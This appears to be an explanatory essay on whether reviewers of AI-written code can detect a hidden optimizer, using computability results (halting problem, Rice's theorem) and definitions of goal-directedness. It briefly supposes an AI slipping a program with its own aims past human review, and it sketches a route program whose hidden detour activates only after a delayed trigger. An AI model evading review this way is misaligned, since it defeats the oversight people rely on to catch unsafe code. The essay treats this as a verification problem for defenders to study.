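# Can a reviewer tell whether an AI-written program contains an optimizer? Limits from computability and obfuscation

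## The question, and the ideas from computing it rests on

Code reviewers ordinarily check a program for mistakes before anyone uses it. When an AI wrote the program, they may also have to determine whether running it would start something that pursues a goal of its own. That question belongs as much to the theory of computation as to AI safety. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a program that schedules its nurses, and the AI returns several thousand lines of code. The program produces sensible rosters for a few test weeks. A reviewer must then decide, from the code, whether it is safe to run.

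A hospital's scheduling program is an awkward case because the hospital wants it to contain an optimizer, which is a part of a program that compares possible outputs or actions by how well they serve an objective and picks a high-scoring one. A decent scheduling program scores many possible rosters and keeps a good one. The reviewer worries that the code contains a second optimizer, or that the first one's objective isn't quite the hospital's.

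The question matters to anyone who hopes that an AI that only writes code is safer than one that acts. The hope is partly justified, because code can't send messages or move money until someone runs it, and a person can review it first. Most of the safety comes from that review, since an AI with aims of its own would not have to act on them itself if it could get a program with those aims past the reviewer.

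Reviewers have a great deal of AI-written code to look at. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, who on average attributed about 47% of their previous month's code entirely to AI agents and about 27% entirely to themselves. (These are self-reports in broad brackets, and the averages across all categories add up to more than 100%.) *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace.

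*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that a vendor of review software sponsored. Of those surveyed, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

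Public records of open-source projects show less human checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible human involvement in only 16%. The count misses maintainers who read a change and silently approve it. In projects that also had human-written changes, people were visibly involved in roughly 30% of changes, whether a human or an agent had written them, so the low figure may reflect open-source habits more than trust in AI. Projects also seem to prioritize which changes they review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that unreviewed agent changes became less common over time, and that projects which merge some changes unreviewed skipped review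 for 69% of agent-written test changes but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes.

The 58% is probably the most relevant of these numbers for the hospital's reviewer. Someone who has the gist of several thousand lines of code can explain what they are for but could still miss an unwanted optimizer, which would be in the details.

### Programs as data

More time and more reviewers would help with that, but determining whether they could ever be enough requires a definition of "method" broad enough to cover every tool that anyone might build. Alan Turing provided one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to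 enter next. With enough tape and time, the machine can compute anything that a program in Python or C can, and nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that it can't carry out. In this theory, an algorithm is any procedure that such a machine can carry out. A human reviewer who works through a fixed checklist is also carrying out an algorithm, so any limit on algorithms applies to the checklist too.

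A rule table is finite, so it can serve as input to another machine. Turing wrote state number 3 as the letter D followed by three As, and encoded the rest of the table similarly. Replacing each letter with a digit turns the whole table into one long number. Turing then described a universal machine, which takes the number of any other machine, together with an input, and reproduces what that machine would do. Ordinary software depends on the same idea: compilers, virus scanners and AI review tools all take programs as input. A program can also take its own text as input.

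Programs with different text can compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by looping through them and keeping a running total, while another evaluates *n*(*n* + 1)/2 without a loop. Both return 5050 when *n* is 100, and they agree on every other input. You can think of a function as an endless table that pairs each input with an output and has a blank wherever the program would run forever. A behavioral property, such as returning 5050 for 100, depends only on that table. A structural property, such as keeping a running total, depends on how the program gets its outputs. The reviewer may care about both kinds, and they raise different difficulties.

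### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single algorithm always finishes and answers correctly for every program, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. An undecidable question can still be semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no".

Whether a program halts (finishes) on a given input within a year is decidable. As the mathematician Gregory Chaitin remarks in the lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, one can run it for a year and see. Without the time limit, the same approach gives only semi-decidability. If the program halts, whoever is running it will eventually find out, but if it doesn't, they will wait forever without learning that it never halts.

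Could something cleverer than waiting settle the matter? This is the halting problem, and the answer is no. The usual proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out in a paragraph, begins by supposing the opposite. Suppose somebody has written a subroutine `halts(p, x)` that takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and returns True if *p* would halt on *x* and False if it would run forever. Then anyone could write this:

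```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass    # loop forever
    else:
        return              # stop at once
```

The program *q* takes the text of a program *p*, calls the subroutine to find out whether *p* would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Since *q* is also a program, it can be run on its own text.

1. If `halts(q, q)` returns True, *q* enters the endless loop and never halts. True was the wrong answer.
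2. If `halts(q, q)` returns False, *q* stops at once. False was the wrong answer.

The subroutine is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong. The rest of *q* is an ordinary branch, loop and return, so the subroutine cannot exist.

In a 1965 letter, reproduced by the blogger egdaylight, the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey shortened the argument to a three-line routine. The routine takes no input and refers to itself by name. It jumps back to its own beginning if the tester reports that it terminates, and returns otherwise. The longer version has the advantage that the code of *q* never mentions *q*. Self-reference arises only when someone gives the program its own text as input, which is hard to object to once programs are treated as data.

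The proof also applies to real, imperfect checkers. If any actual program is used as `halts`, the recipe yields a *q* on which it fails, either by giving a wrong answer or by never answering. In the second case *q* hangs too, because it is waiting for the answer. Adding *q* to a list of exceptions fixes only that case, because the amended checker is a new program with its own *q*.

Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu find the credit fair only with qualifications, because Turing's machines run forever by design and his 1936 paper never discusses halting. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in print in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Turing did prove that no method can decide whether any given program will ever print a given symbol, which logicians now call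 the printing problem. It is equivalent to the halting problem, in that a method for either would give a method for the other. The printing problem is closer to a reviewer's concerns, because asking whether a program will ever send a given instruction has the same form as asking whether it will ever print a given symbol. Rice's theorem extends the result to every behavioral property that some programs have and others lack.

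Halting is semi-decidable, because running a program for long enough will confirm that it halts if it does, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program never halts. Suppose one could, in finite time. We could then alternate between running one step of that algorithm on *p* and *x* and one step of *p* itself on *x*. Exactly one of the two would eventually finish, and we would know from which one it was whether *p* halts on *x*. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The same limit applies to whether a program ever prints a given symbol. If a program is going to do something forbidden on a given input, running it for long enough will reveal this, though perhaps too late to be useful. A reviewer wants assurance that the program never will, and no general method can provide that in every case where it is true.

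### What a checker can get wrong

A checker that approves or rejects programs can make two kinds of error. A miss is approving a program that lacks the required property, and a false alarm is rejecting one that has it. The halting proof shows that no checker that always gives an answer can avoid both errors on all programs. Avoiding just one is easy. For example, a checker that rejects every program never misses, but it is useless.

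A sound checker never approves a program that lacks the required property, though it may reject programs that have it. To check that programs always halt, a simple sound checker could approve only those that contain no loops and no subroutines that call themselves, directly or through others, and that use only basic operations known to finish. Any such program always halts. Of the two adding programs, this checker approves the one with the formula and rejects the one with the running total, even though both always halt and compute the same function. The rejection is a false alarm, and the author can get approval by rewriting the program.

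Any sound checker for halting that always reaches a verdict rejects at least one harmless program. An example is the program *q* built from the checker, running on its own text. If the checker approved it, *q* would loop forever and the approval would be a miss. The checker therefore rejects it, and *q* halts. How many harmless programs are rejected, and whether they include the ones people need, varies enormously from checker to checker and can't be determined from the theorem. For the hospital, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to a rewrite or a delay, while a miss means that the unwanted optimizer runs.

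The halting theorem means that every checker fails on some program, but that program may differ from one checker to the next. "Undecidable" describes a question about infinitely many programs, so the term doesn't apply to the single program a reviewer is examining. For one program and one input, either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. The reviewer needs a reason to trust one over the other, and there is often a good one. For example, automatic tools have proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Even for *q*, anyone who has followed the proof and knows what the checker returns can predict exactly what the program will do.

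It can still be very hard to predict what a single program will do. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints another digit each time it finds a new pair. A beginner could read the code, but whether it will keep printing digits forever depends on whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which was an open question when they wrote. The difficulty is in the number theory, and a proof about the primes would remove it. A reviewer who finds such a search in a program for scheduling nurses can reject the code without waiting for the proof.

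## What it means for a program to contain an optimizer

A reviewer who looks for an optimizer in a program needs to know what would count as one, and researchers disagree about this even for very small programs. Suppose a van delivers parcels along a single straight road. The depot is at one end, and the house numbers run from 1 to 20 going away from it. Each morning a program receives the set of houses that have a parcel, and it returns the order of visits that gets the last parcel delivered after the shortest drive. Here are three ways to write it in Python, leaving out the definitions of `distance` and `TABLE`:

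```
def a(parcels):
    return min(permutations(parcels), key=distance)

def b(parcels):
    return TABLE[parcels]

def c(parcels):
    return tuple(sorted(parcels))
```

Program A tries every possible delivery order, calculates how far the van would drive for each, and keeps the shortest. Program B looks up the day's parcels in a table that somebody filled in beforehand. Program C sorts the house numbers in ascending order, which happens to give the best route on this road because any other order makes the van double back. All three programs give the same answers, but A becomes far too slow as the number of parcels grows. Ten parcels have 3,628,800 possible orders, and with twenty parcels A would run for about 77 years at a billion orders a second.

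Only A contains an optimizer by the definition used so far, because only A compares possible routes. But some of the most carefully worked-out definitions depend only on what a program does, not on how it works. By those definitions, either all three programs contain an optimizer or none of them does.

### Definitions based on behavior

A program shows goal-directed behavior if we can predict its outputs well by assuming that it pursues some objective, regardless of how it works internally. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

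Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a probability. They compare two explanations of a record of inputs and outputs. The "device" explanation describes directly which outputs follow which inputs. The "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. Each explanation gives some probability to what the system actually did. If *D* is that probability under the device explanation and *G* is that probability under the agent explanation, and neither explanation starts out as the favorite, Bayes' rule gives

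P(agent | record) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Both *G* and *D* are weighted averages, *G* over many possible goals and *D* over many possible devices. In the most general version, a device whose description takes *ℓ* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so simple descriptions count for more. A falling stone is classified as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the parabolic shape of its path. A thermostat is on the borderline, because the rule "heat when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, looks very much like an agent even when it picks moves without looking ahead, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go has a short description.

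The formula also gives sensible results in a small grid world where the possible goals are colored balloons. When a triangle went straight to one balloon, its moves were about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, its moves were several hundred million times more probable under the device explanation.

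The three route programs produce the same record, so they get the same score. On this road the score would probably be close to the thermostat's, because "visit the houses in ascending order" is about as simple as "keep the drive short". That is an odd result for A, which is clearly an optimizer.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. For every level of success that is attainable, they construct the most random way of behaving that reaches that level. This gives a range of models, from an incompetent pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, that assume as little as possible about anything else. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these models, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

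MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *m* is one of the models, *d* is a decision the system makes given information *s*, and *k* is the number of options it has. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a single two-way choice.

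With three parcels there are six possible orders and one of them is shortest, so programs A, B and C all score log 6, or about 1.79, for the goal of a short drive. With one parcel they score zero, because there is only one order. With twenty they score about 42. The score is best read as the amount of evidence that the behavior isn't an accident. Larger problems leave room for more evidence, and easy goals provide less. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target region in a grid world, optimal behavior scored lower for reaching it, because more ways of behaving would have done well. A system that reliably does as badly as possible can score as high as one that reliably does as well as possible, because neither behavior is likely to be an accident.

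Neither measure involves changing the world to see how the system responds. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) think this is a mistake. Their example in *Discovering Agents* is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. They also argue that the agents-and-devices approach can't work when a system has only a few possible behaviors, because naming a goal can't shorten a description that is already very short.

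Their formal test is a series of experiments on a causal diagram. Each variable in the diagram, such as the mouse's move or the cheese's position, has a second node for the mechanism that sets it. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in how some outcome comes about, and stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything. For example, a mouse that usually finds the cheese on the right should start going left if the cheese is mostly on the left instead and the mouse has a chance to learn this.

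We can try the same thing on the van. Suppose the council connects the far end of the road back to the depot and makes the loop one-way, running from house 20 down to house 1. Visiting the houses in descending order is now the shortest route. If somebody updates the map that `distance` uses, A switches to descending order immediately, while B and C don't change. So only A counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether you include the process that created it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, so do B and whoever filled in its table. If an AI filled in the table, the agent that a reviewer should worry about may be that AI.

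The other complication is that updating A's map arguably means editing A. If the map were an ordinary input instead, the three programs would no longer behave identically. A single test with a second map would show the difference, but only because that map is outside the inputs on which they agree. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the related point that external obstacles can stop a system from acting as it otherwise would, so a record of its behavior may understate what it can do.

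### The structural definition, and the dispute over it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper gives a bottle cap as a contrasting example. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but its designer did all the optimizing.

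In program A, `permutations` supplies the options, `distance` is the objective and `min` makes the choice. B, like the bottle cap, does no optimization itself, but it may be a product of optimization, since somebody may have filled its table by running A for a very long time.

Even if A and B give the same answers, the difference between them matters, partly because of what each can do in situations that nobody prepared for. B can return only the rows that somebody put there, and a patient reviewer could in principle read them all. A can produce a route that nobody has ever looked at, and if its objective is slightly wrong, it will find the routes that exploit the error.

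However, internal search may not be the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but concede it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

There is a fairly clear case that search is not sufficient. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes a system that solves an optimization problem from one that pushes its environment in some direction. A solver for linear programs (problems of maximizing a weighted sum under constraints) does the first without the second. If it were connected to a robot, there would be no particular reason to expect the robot to steer toward anything. Program A is similar, since it returns a list of houses and stops. Search may not be necessary either, because a simple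 reinforcement learner that stores a value for each situation and action will gradually learn to steer its environment without any internal optimization algorithm that Skalse would recognize.

Some commenters on Skalse's post thought this distinction was less secure. One imagined a solver that also searches for faster ways to do its own calculation. If its options include arbitrary programs, the fastest might be one that acquires more hardware, so the solver would act on the outside world without anyone asking it to. This seems right to me only for solvers with very broad options, and `permutations(parcels)` contains only orders of houses.

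 A reviewer can see from that one line how far A's search could ever reach.

What counts as search is also unclear. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) notes that textbook algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and refine the pool, but that people rarely work this way. Someone planning a long trip starts from constraints that any good plan must satisfy, such as booking a flight and getting to the airport, and may never compare two complete plans. A program that worked like this might not contain a list of candidates or a score for whole solutions, so a reviewer who looked for those could miss it.

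Even program C is a debatable case. Some sorting routines repeatedly swap neighboring items that are in the wrong order, and every swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by one. You could call that a search through possible orders to minimize the number of out-of-order pairs. The definition doesn't clearly exclude this description, though most programmers would find it silly. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, which covers the same material as the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

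### Every program maximizes something

A more basic problem with definitions based on behavior is that every program maximizes some utility function. For any program, one can define a function that assigns 1 to the program's actual output and 0 to any other. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap is, in this sense, optimal at behaving like a bottle cap. Likewise, a broken route program that visits houses in alphabetical order of the residents' surnames maximizes a utility function that rewards that order.

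So "this program maximizes a utility function" is true of every program, and a reviewer learns nothing from it. A useful definition has to limit which objectives count, and there are a few ways to do this.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure lets the user restrict the objective to a set of variables that leaves out the system's own actions. For the van, we might allow utility functions that depend on the distance driven but not on the order of visits. The surname program then scores poorly, because its distances vary widely. Without such a restriction, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative.

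Another option is to penalize complicated objectives. The trivial utility function has to include a full description of what the program does, so it is roughly as long as the shortest program that does the same thing, or longer. Assuming that the program maximizes this function doesn't make its behavior any easier to predict. The structural definition avoids the problem differently, by counting only an objective that the program itself represents and uses.

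The restriction on variables means that a reviewer can miss a program's goal. Suppose a fourth route program takes the van past a particular shop whenever it can do so without adding much distance. If the reviewer measures only distance, the program looks like a slightly worse version of A. The reviewer can detect the goal of passing the shop only by including "passes the shop" among the variables. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG can be misleadingly low in such cases, and that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system has no goal.

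Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement reveals how well a system fits the observer's model of it. For example, a mouse's run through a maze fits wanting a particular piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting to stop being hungry, and an observer can keep adding details to the goal forever. The model also has to leave things out. The standard causal diagrams assume a single decision-maker. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

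They don't think that looking inside the system solves this, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence about source code, though. A list of weights has no labels, whereas anyone who reads Python can see what A is minimizing. (An author who wanted to hide the objective could of course make it much harder to see.)

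The argument about observers is correct, but it weakens these measures less than it seems to. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, and two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Orseau and colleagues openly call their probability subjective, and MEG is defined relative to variables the user must name. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings. The question "is the program goal-directed?" is therefore incomplete, but a reviewer could investigate whether the program's rosters depend on anything other than staffing needs and the nurses' requests.

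### When behavior reveals structure

A, B and C behave identically, so testing on the agreed inputs can't show which of them a reviewer has. (Timing them would help, but running time doesn't count as behavior here.) The road is an unusually easy problem, though, and B and C might not be possible on harder ones, so behavior may still reveal structure there. Researchers use the name "agent structure problem" for the general question of whether a program that behaves like an agent across a wide enough range of situations must also be built like one.

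Tables are the obvious counterexample, because a table can reproduce any behavior on a finite set of inputs. The usual reply is that they get too big. B's input is 20 yes-or-no facts, one for each house, so its table needs 2^20 rows, or about a million, which fit in a small file. With 60 houses it would need 2^60 rows, or about 10^18, and even at one byte per row the table would fill more than a million one-terabyte drives. So a program of ordinary size that gives good answers for every 60-house input must compute them somehow rather than look them up in a table.

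But C also works out its answers, in one line, for any number of houses, so the size argument rules out B but not C. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a book of optimal chess openings, which a much shorter program could replace by searching through the consequences of moves. That is a good reason to expect search wherever a short program does well and no simple rule is available. But *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Search also takes time, so a program that has to answer quickly may do better with stored knowledge or rules of thumb.

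The strength of the argument therefore depends on the problem. Nobody knows a simple rule that always gives the shortest route on an arbitrary street map, so a small program that always finds it is very probably searching. Scheduling nurses is more like the street map than the single road. But many programs do well without being perfect, and a large collection of rules of thumb can do that too.

A firmer result concerns finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one controls the van, and after reaching the end of the road the van must return to exactly the houses where nobody answered the door. With 20 houses there are 2^20 patterns of absence, and each requires a different return trip. If the machine were in the same state after two different patterns, it would make the same return trip after both (assuming it gets no new information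 on the way), and one of the trips would be wrong. A controller that handles every pattern therefore needs at least 1,048,576 states, or 20 bits of memory, and must contain some record of who was out, whatever its code looks like.

This inference from behavior to structure holds however the program was written, but it is quite limited. Robust behavior requires the controller to store information, which it could use by following a fixed rule without comparing options. The states could be 20 tidy flags or an encoding that no reviewer could decipher.

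### World models

The best-known recent theorem of this kind concerns a richer sort of internal content, a predictive model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, and that one can extract it from the agent's choices alone.

A world model here means an estimate of the transition probabilities, which are the chances *P* that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as part of its input, and always responds to the same situation in the same way. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences,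 and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. Finally, the agent has to be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. Under these conditions, the extracted estimate of each *P* is off by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a transition that happens 70% of the time and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001.

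The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the van gets through a level crossing without stopping 70% of the time, and we want to find that number without watching the crossing. We give the agent the goal of either turning left first and then getting through on at most *k* of the next 100 attempts, or turning right first and then getting through on more than *k*. The first turn doesn't affect the crossing, so it only commits the agent to one side of the bet. A competent agent turns right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large. It switches at around 70, which gives us the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

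The theorem holds only if the bets involve long sequences of attempts. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. The competence requirement, though, seems stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and improved with depth at about the predicted rate.

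Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin to pick its side of each bet will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, the paper also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log *n* / *n*, faster than the original 1/√*n*.

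Cifuentes's extension to agents that see only part of the state is stranger, as the paper acknowledges. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true, hidden states. The agent needs the right odds only for its first move, when it places its bet. After that, it can succeed by moving at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

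*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces competence at every goal with competence on average, and allows randomizing. The key step is a formula for a single bet. If the better side wins with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent picks the worse side with probability *w*, then the fraction of achievable success it loses is *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*). An agent that loses at most 10% of achievable success on bets where the better side wins 75% of the time can therefore pick the wrong side at most 15% of the time. So an agent that does well on average must get most of the clear-cut bets right, and it can't do that without the information that settles them.

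For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi proves a version of the automaton argument that allows the agent some mistakes. It shows that the agent's memory must be in different states after histories that call for clearly different bets. Nayebi doesn't recover the transition probabilities in this case, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observable behavior. Nayebi is also explicit that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never require it to tell apart.

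A world model is not by itself an optimizer. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. Their extraction procedure does not examine the agent's internals. A table with the right action for every goal and history would choose the same actions as a planner, and the procedure would extract the same model from both.

Such a table could never exist in practice, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real program that met the conditions would therefore have to store information in compressed form and compute its actions from that. This is perhaps the strongest conclusion that behavior alone supports, and it doesn't show whether the computation compares options or applies a very good set of rules. To find out, a reviewer would have to examine the program itself. Researchers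 have found some evidence of planning in trained networks, but these are much harder to examine than a few lines of Python.

The theorems also don't apply to most programs that a reviewer will see, because programs such as a nurse scheduler, or A, B and C, don't accept arbitrary goals. In A, a reviewer doesn't need the theorems to find the model, which is the map inside `distance`. If A printed every route with its length instead of using `min` to pick one, it would still contain the model, the options and the scores, but the driver would make the choice.

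## Rice's theorem and programs that behave as if they had a goal

A definition based on behavior would suit a reviewer well if a tool could apply it. The tool would work out what a program does, disregard how, and return a verdict on whether the program behaves as if it had a goal. No tool can do this for every program. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that a property of programs is undecidable whenever it meets two conditions. The property must be behavioral, so that two programs with the same table of inputs and outputs either both have it or both lack it. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. (Rice worked with the set of numbers that a program outputs. The version for whole tables, which is now standard, has a very similar proof.)

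### The proof

Suppose somebody has written a subroutine `goal_directed(p)` that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly returns True or False. Let `plan` be a program that finds the shortest delivery route on an ordinary street map, and suppose the definition counts it as goal-directed. Now take any program M at all, with its input built in, and put it in front of the planner:

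```
def w(parcels):
    M()                     # any program whatsoever
    return plan(parcels)
```

W makes no use of anything M computes. All that matters is whether M finishes.

1. If M halts, W moves on to the planner and returns the shortest route for every set of parcels. Its table is the same as the planner's, so W is goal-directed.
2. If M runs forever, W never reaches the planner and never returns anything. Its table is blank, so W isn't goal-directed.

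Anyone could therefore find out whether M halts by writing out the text of W and passing it to `goal_directed`, without running W. Since M could be any program, this would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so `goal_directed` can't exist.

The first case depends on the property being behavioral. W's text differs from the planner's, and W might take a century longer to answer, but neither difference shows up in the table. The second case assumes that a program that never answers isn't goal-directed, which isn't obvious. In the formula of Orseau and colleagues, an empty record is equally probable under the agent and device explanations, so a silent program gets a probability of exactly one half. A tool would flag it if the threshold were "at least one half" but not if it were "more than one half".

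If the silent program does count as goal-directed, the proof needs only a small change. We replace the planner with a program that doesn't count, such as one that sends the van round in circles. W is then goal-directed exactly when M runs forever, so we can again use the subroutine to decide whether M halts. Because the property is non-trivial, there is always a program that differs from the silent one in whether it has the property, and we can run that program after M. The same change works for safety properties such as "never sends the van past a particular shop", which a program that never answers satisfies automatically.

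Both versions of the proof rely on programs that hang, and a hospital could reasonably refuse any scheduler that isn't known to finish. That helps less than one might hope. Rice proved the same result for methods that have to work only on programs that always answer, and pointed out that an even stricter limit on the programs, which amounts to fixing a maximum for every loop before it starts, makes no difference. His result concerns the whole set of outputs, though, and some questions about tables do become easy. To find out what a program that always finishes does with Tuesday's parcels, one can run it on Tuesday's parcels. Questions about all inputs remain undecidable, as this program shows. Its second input is the number of days since the van company started using it:

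```
def v(parcels, day):
    if halts_within(M, day):     # run M for at most `day` steps
        return detour(parcels)   # a route past the shop
    return plan(parcels)
```

V always returns an answer, because running M for a limited number of steps takes limited time. If M halts after 400 steps, the detours begin on day 400. If M never halts, V behaves exactly like the planner forever. So a method for deciding whether programs like V ever make a detour would also decide whether M halts.

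A company that cares only about the next century could settle the question by running M for 36,525 steps, which takes a computer well under a second. Limits on time and memory make such questions decidable in principle, but the check can still be infeasible in the worst case, as Franco and Gershenson show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026).

### Which definitions the theorem covers

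The probability of being an agent and the MEG score both depend only on what a system does. Turning either into a yes-or-no property requires choosing a threshold and an environment. The environment matters because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if their first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of it. Once those choices are fixed, some programs score above the threshold and others below it, so Rice's theorem applies. MEG is undefined for a program that never makes a decision, so that case needs a convention, but the proof works with any convention.

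Although these properties are undecidable, researchers have computed both measures from behavior they already had. In the grid world with balloons, a device could follow any of about 280 trillion fixed rules for choosing its next move, yet Orseau and colleagues' formula needs only a count of the moves made in each kind of situation. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm takes the policy as an input, and calculating MEG for a known goal is also manageable in small problems. The models of an imperfect pursuer differ only in a number for how reliably they choose well, and a standard method of gradual improvement finds its best value.

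No method can work out that input, the program's table of outputs, from the text of every program. Suppose M searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. W is then a few lines long. With three parcels and one shortest order, its MEG is log 6 if M halts and undefined if M doesn't. Nobody knew which until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, which showed that M never halts and that W's table is therefore blank. If a program is known to finish and has few enough possible inputs, a reviewer can get the table by running it on every input. A route program for a road of 20 houses would need about a million runs.

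Rice's theorem also applies to programs that interact with the world over time. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows this by treating the task description and any random numbers as the input, and the full history of the interaction as the output, so that an interactive agent becomes an ordinary function.

Whether Rice's theorem covers the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues depends partly on how the program gets its map. If the map is an ordinary input, then "the route changes when the map changes" is a behavioral property and the theorem covers it. If the map is part of the program's text, a planner and a lookup table can behave identically while only the planner counts as an agent, so the property isn't behavioral. The test's result can also depend on whether one counts the process that created the program, which can't be determined from the finished program's outputs.

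The structural definition also fails the behavioral condition, because programs A and B give the same routes but only A contains an optimizer. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't show that finding optimizers is undecidable, and an argument that cites it to show this is incomplete. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that the theorem doesn't cover structural properties, but thinks this matters little because safety is about what a system does. That is right for a reviewer who asks whether any nurse will get an unsafe roster, but less helpful for one who is looking for an unwanted optimizer because optimizers' future outputs are hard to foresee.

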